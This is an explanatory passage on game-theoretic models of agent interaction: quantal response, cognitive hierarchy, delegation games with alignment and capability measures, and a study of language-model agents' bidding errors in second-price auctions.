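Here U_i(a, p₋ᵢ) is the expected value of action a to player i when the others choose with probabilities p₋ᵢ. The formula must hold for all players at once. At the bridge, if both agents behave alike, the chance q that each one waits must satisfy

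q = 1 / (1 + exp(β(14q − 10)))

| β | Chance that each agent waits | Chance that both go | Average value to each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | −1.50 |
| 0.2 | 59% | 17% | −0.73 |
| 1 | 67% | 11% | −0.23 |
| Unlimited | 71% | 8% | 0 |

More reliable choice reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. In the last row, which is a Nash equilibrium, each agent goes just often enough to make the other indifferent between going and waiting. If one agent always let the other go first, they would average 2 each. At β = 1 the game also has two lopsided equilibria, in which one agent goes 98% of the time and the other almost always waits. Two strangers who each expect the other to wait will probably collide.

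McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to data from various experiments. One of their examples, which the software guide *Doing statistical game theory* reworks, is matching pennies with unequal prizes. Suppose player A wins 4 if both coins show heads and 1 if both show tails, while B wins 1 if they differ. In the Nash equilibrium, A still shows heads half the time, because any other share would give B a reason to favour one side. In the quantal response equilibrium with β = 2, A shows heads 72% of the time, because the prize for heads is larger and B's choices are too noisy to fully exploit A's bias.

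A good fit to such data can be weak evidence. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the general theory can explain any behaviour in any game of this type if the researcher is free to choose the pattern of random errors. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games*, a textbook chapter, argues in response that four intuitive assumptions about noisy choice strongly restrict the behaviour the theory allows, even without the Boltzmann formula. A planner that uses the theory should therefore fix the form of the noise, and preferably β, before seeing the behaviour it is trying to predict.

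### Players who think a few steps ahead

Some models limit how far players reason about each other instead of adding noise to their choices. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) define several of them in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*. In a *level-k* model, a level-0 player does not reason about others at all and usually chooses at random. A level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on:

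s_k = best response to s_(k−1)

*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, by Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), assumes instead that a player who thinks k steps ahead expects a mixture of all the lower steps. The share of players at each step follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

A step-k player knows the relative sizes of the lower groups but ignores the possibility that anyone thinks as far ahead as it does. It therefore believes that the share of step-h players is

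g_k(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + … + f(k−1)), for h below k

The table applies both models to the bridge, with τ = 1.5.

| Steps | Share of players | Level-k player expects the other to wait | Level-k choice | Cognitive hierarchy player expects the other to wait | Cognitive hierarchy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | No expectation | Random | No expectation | Random |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | Wait | 50% | Wait |
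| 2 | 25% | 100% | Go | 80% | Go |
| 3 | 13% | 0% | Wait | 55% | Wait |
| 4 | 5% | 100% | Go | 61% | Wait |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, the step-2 players do worst. They go because they expect 1.2 points, but only 64% of all players wait, so going is worth −1.1. Players who think further ahead realise that some others will go, so they wait. In the level-k model, extra thinking doesn't help in the same way, because each level reverses the choice of the level below. When two level-2 players meet, both go, each certain of gaining 4 points, and both lose 10.

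The best-known evidence comes from a game in which people choose numbers from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Camerer and colleagues report that groups typically average between 20 and 35 the first time they play, and approach 0 only after playing repeatedly. Random choices average 50, so a step-1 player picks 33. At τ = 1.61, the median estimate from 24 data sets from this game, a step-2 player picks about 26 and the group averages around 30. Values of τ between 1 and 2 also account for results from nearly 100 games.

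People come much closer to equilibrium in games where they decide whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. The number who enter nearly matches the number of places, even the first time they play. The bridge is such a game, with two players and one place. In the cognitive hierarchy model, 64% of players wait, which is not far from the 71% in equilibrium. Half of the random players and all of the step-2 players go, everyone else waits, and their mistakes partly offset. A population can therefore look nearly rational on average while a quarter of its members act on a badly wrong prediction.

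The model also wrongly predicts how people play the guessing game with only two players. The lower number always wins in that version, so everyone who thinks even one step ahead should choose 0. Camerer and colleagues found more zeros with two players than with three, but far fewer than the model predicts.

The results also depend on how level-0 agents are assumed to behave. If they were polite and waited more than 71% of the time, level-1 agents would go and level-2 agents would wait, the reverse of the pattern in the table. Wright and Leyton-Brown note that more detailed level-0 rules have substantially improved predictions. Under the test they propose, such a rule is still free of reasoning about others only if the player's behaviour can be computed from a single score for each outcome, such as the player's own payoff or the total for everyone. A step-1 player needs only its own payoffs,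 since it expects everyone else to choose at random. With τ = 1.5, 56% of players are at steps 0 and 1, so their choices at the bridge do not depend on what they think the planner wants.

Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) combine the two approaches in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*. In their model, players differ in β and may be wrong about others' β. In one version, players cannot imagine anyone much more reliable than themselves. The cognitive hierarchy is a limiting case of this version, in which everyone except the random players responds perfectly to those beliefs. In their experiments, people chose noisily but responded to payoffs, differed in reliability, and in some games underestimated each other. However, the competing models fitted about equally well in most of the games.

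Underestimating others would make the planner at the bridge too cautious. If the other agent's β is 1 but the planner assumes 0.3, the planner expects it to wait 65% of the time. The planner therefore waits and gives up the 2.3 points that going would have been worth.

### When agents act for different people

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study agents that each act for one person, called a principal. The principals do not act, but their values determine how good the outcome is. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. Losses can arise in four ways.

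| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control (a car and its own passenger) | The car prefers the motorway, but the passenger prefers the scenic route | The car miscalculates which route is best |
| Cooperation (the cars with each other) | Both cars want the motorway to themselves | The cars cannot plan and communicate well enough to avoid congestion |

A car gets 6 points on the motorway and 2 on the beach road. If both cars choose the same route, each loses 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is better whatever the other car does, so two rational cars both take it and get 3 each. If they split up, one gets 6 and the other 2, for an average of 4. The passengers therefore lose an average of 1 point compared with splitting up, even if each car has exactly the same values as its passenger and chooses perfectly.

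*Individual alignment* compares the values of an agent and its principal over all outcomes. Like Skalse and Abate's measure, it ignores differences in scale and starting point:

IA = 1 − ½ × distance between the normalised utilities

Alignment is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. Suppose a car at the narrow bridge counts a collision as a loss of 2 points, when its passenger would lose 10. The car's alignment with its passenger is 0.74, using the distance measure from the paper's experiments. The car goes whenever it estimates that the other car is more than one third likely to wait, while its passenger would want it to go only if that chance was above 71%.

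*Individual capability* is 1 − ε, where ε is the share of the available value that the agent fails to get. If an agent's best response to the others is worth 10, its worst is worth 0, and it gets 9, its capability is 0.9. At the bridge, the planner was mistaken about both the other agent's values and that agent's β. Both mistakes count as failures of capability because the planner wanted the right thing but chose the wrong way to get it. It lost only about a point, but its capability there was 0 because going was the worse of its two options.

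*Collective alignment* measures how close each agent's preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest total for everyone. It gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. It is about 0.35 for the cars choosing a route and 0.73 for the agents at the bridge, whose strongest wish is to avoid the same collision.

*Collective capability* measures how well agents overcome their conflicting incentives. Let w\* be the best average the agents can achieve, w₀ the average in their worst Nash equilibrium, and w_ε the average in the worst outcome consistent with their individual errors. Their collective capability is CC if they achieve at least w_ε + CC × (w\* − w₀). It is 0 for cars that always meet on the motorway and 1 for cars that always split up. The definition does not depend on how the agents achieve their average, so a norm such as giving way to the car on the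 right counts as much as a negotiation.

### Bounds on the principals' loss

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the principals' average loss, compared with their best possible outcome, is at most

(4K/n) × Σ m̂_i(1 − IA_i) + r\* × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + R

Here n is the number of principals, m̂_i is the strength of principal i's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how distance is measured. The first term covers misaligned agents. The terms in square brackets cover individual errors and failures to cooperate, and r\* converts them from the agents' scale to the principals'. R is a correction that can be zero when the ratio between an agent's scale and its principal's is the same for every agent, or when all the agents want the same thing.

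If the two cars' passengers share the cars' values, the bound is exactly the 1 point that the passengers lose. In other cases it is looser. The car that underrates collisions adds 5.4 points to the bound, in a game where the average can only range from −10 to 2.

R matters because perfect alignment and perfect capability still don't guarantee the highest total for the principals. Suppose one passenger would gain 4 points from crossing the bridge first and the other would gain 6. The first passenger's car doubles all its numbers, which leaves its preferences unchanged. If the two cars maximise the sum of their own numbers, they compare 8 with 6 and let the passenger who gains less cross first. The result is still efficient, since nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

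A separate bound covers losses that no amount of skill could prevent. If every agent could have its favourite outcome at once, the cars would average 6, but the best they can actually do is 4. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this gap is at most

(K/n) × Σ m_i × (1 − CA)

where m_i is the strength of agent i's preferences and CA is collective alignment. For the cars it gives 2.8, compared with the true gap of 2.

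Small individual errors can also combine into very large losses. Suppose each of two agents gets 1 if both choose option A. If the other agent chooses B, A is worth 0.00100, B is worth 0.00099 and C is worth nothing. An agent that also chooses B gives up only 1% of what it could get, so its capability is 0.99. But if both agents choose B, each gets 0.00099 instead of 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that however small the errors are, some game allows almost the worst possible result. They also show that the loss stays small in games where small errors cannot move play far from an equilibrium.

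Sourbut and colleagues checked the bounds on random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one of the four measures while holding the others at 0.9, with 25 games at each step, and the principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in small games. The same relationships held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the bounds became looser. Random games may not resemble real encounters, so the relative importance of the measures could differ on a road or in a market.

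### Estimating the causes from limited observation

To find out why an encounter went badly, an observer has to estimate the four measures. Alignment is easier to estimate than capability, because the observer needs only a sample of outcomes with the payoffs to every agent and principal. To estimate capability, the observer also needs to know what the agents could have achieved with choices they may never make. If it only sees the agents together, it also can't tell how well each would do alone.

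Sourbut and colleagues therefore assume that no payoff is negative and that the observer sees the agents acting both separately and together. The lowest average the agents achieve together, divided by the highest, then gives an upper limit on collective capability as the data accumulate. A similar ratio bounds each agent's individual capability. In tests on 100 random games with up to 10,000 outcomes, the estimates of alignment were far more accurate than those of capability.

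Even the easier estimate assumes that the observer can see the principals' payoffs. An observer that must infer those payoffs from the principals' behaviour has to first separate their values from their mistakes.

The total loss across a population also depends on how often agents with conflicting goals meet. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, by Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), defines misalignment as the probability that two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals. If everyone holds one of two opposed goals, this probability is about 50% when the population is evenly split and 18% when it is split 90 to 10. With k goals that all conflict, the maximum probability approaches (k − 1)/k in large populations.

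The model measures conflict but, as Kierans and colleagues say, does not address whether outcomes are good or bad for the agents. It also assumes that agents with the same goal never conflict. Two agents that both want to cross the bridge first would count as perfectly aligned unless the researcher described their goals as "the northern car goes first" and "the southern car goes first".

### Bidding by the wrong plan

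In some encounters, an agent can act optimally without predicting what others will do. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder, whatever the others do. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) used this auction to study language-model agents in *Engineering Simplicity*. Each agent knew its own value, drawn at random from $0 to $49, and bid against two others. The agents didn't need to infer each other's values, so any error came from an agent's own limited capability.

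The main tests used four older models that still made enough mistakes to study: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. All four bid too low on average, by between $0.50 and $5.30. Each agent wrote a short plan before bidding, so the researchers could compare the two. When a plan named an amount, as most did, the bid differed from it by only $0.28 to $0.82 on average, depending on the model. Across the models, bids typically missed the item's value by about $3.20, so most of the error was already in the plan.

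The most common plan was to bid slightly less than the item was worth, to leave a profit. That makes sense in an auction where winners pay their own bids, but not in this one. GPT-4o stated such a plan in 60% to 68% of cases, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. The largest errors came from plans that did not relate the bid to the item's value. Bids under those plans differed from the value by $5.51 on average.

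The plans are text the models produced, not a full record of how they decided, and copying a number from a plan is easy. The comparison shows that the wrong amount was already in the plan before the agent submitted its bid, but not why the model chose it.

Under this auction's rules, an error in the bid also costs much less than its size suggests, whereas under the rules at the bridge small mistakes lead to large losses. A bidder who values the item at $40 and bids $35 loses out only if the highest rival bid falls between those amounts. Against two rivals who bid their true values, bidding $35 lowers the bidder's expected profit by about $0.37, from $8.86.

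When a prompt asked the agents what the other bidders were likely to do, their average error rose from $3.16 to $3.93. Setting out what would happen if the agent won or lost, and explaining that its bid did not set the price, reduced the error from $3.20 to $1.29. Neither effect was statistically significant in a stricter test that treated the four models as the only independent observations. Zhu and colleagues note that thinking about others could help in tasks where the best action depends on what others do, as it does at the bridge.

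Switching to an ascending auction also reduced the average underbid in all four models, and Gemma's fell from $5.30 to $0.30. In this format, the price rises step by step and each agent only has to say whether it will stay in.

Four newer models, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, bid almost perfectly under the standard rules, with an average error of $0.03. But when the researchers reworded the payment rule to say that the other bids set a "price to win", Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the best strategy for an auction in which winners pay their own bids, then used that strategy even though this auction had a different payment rule. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid correctly under the new wording.
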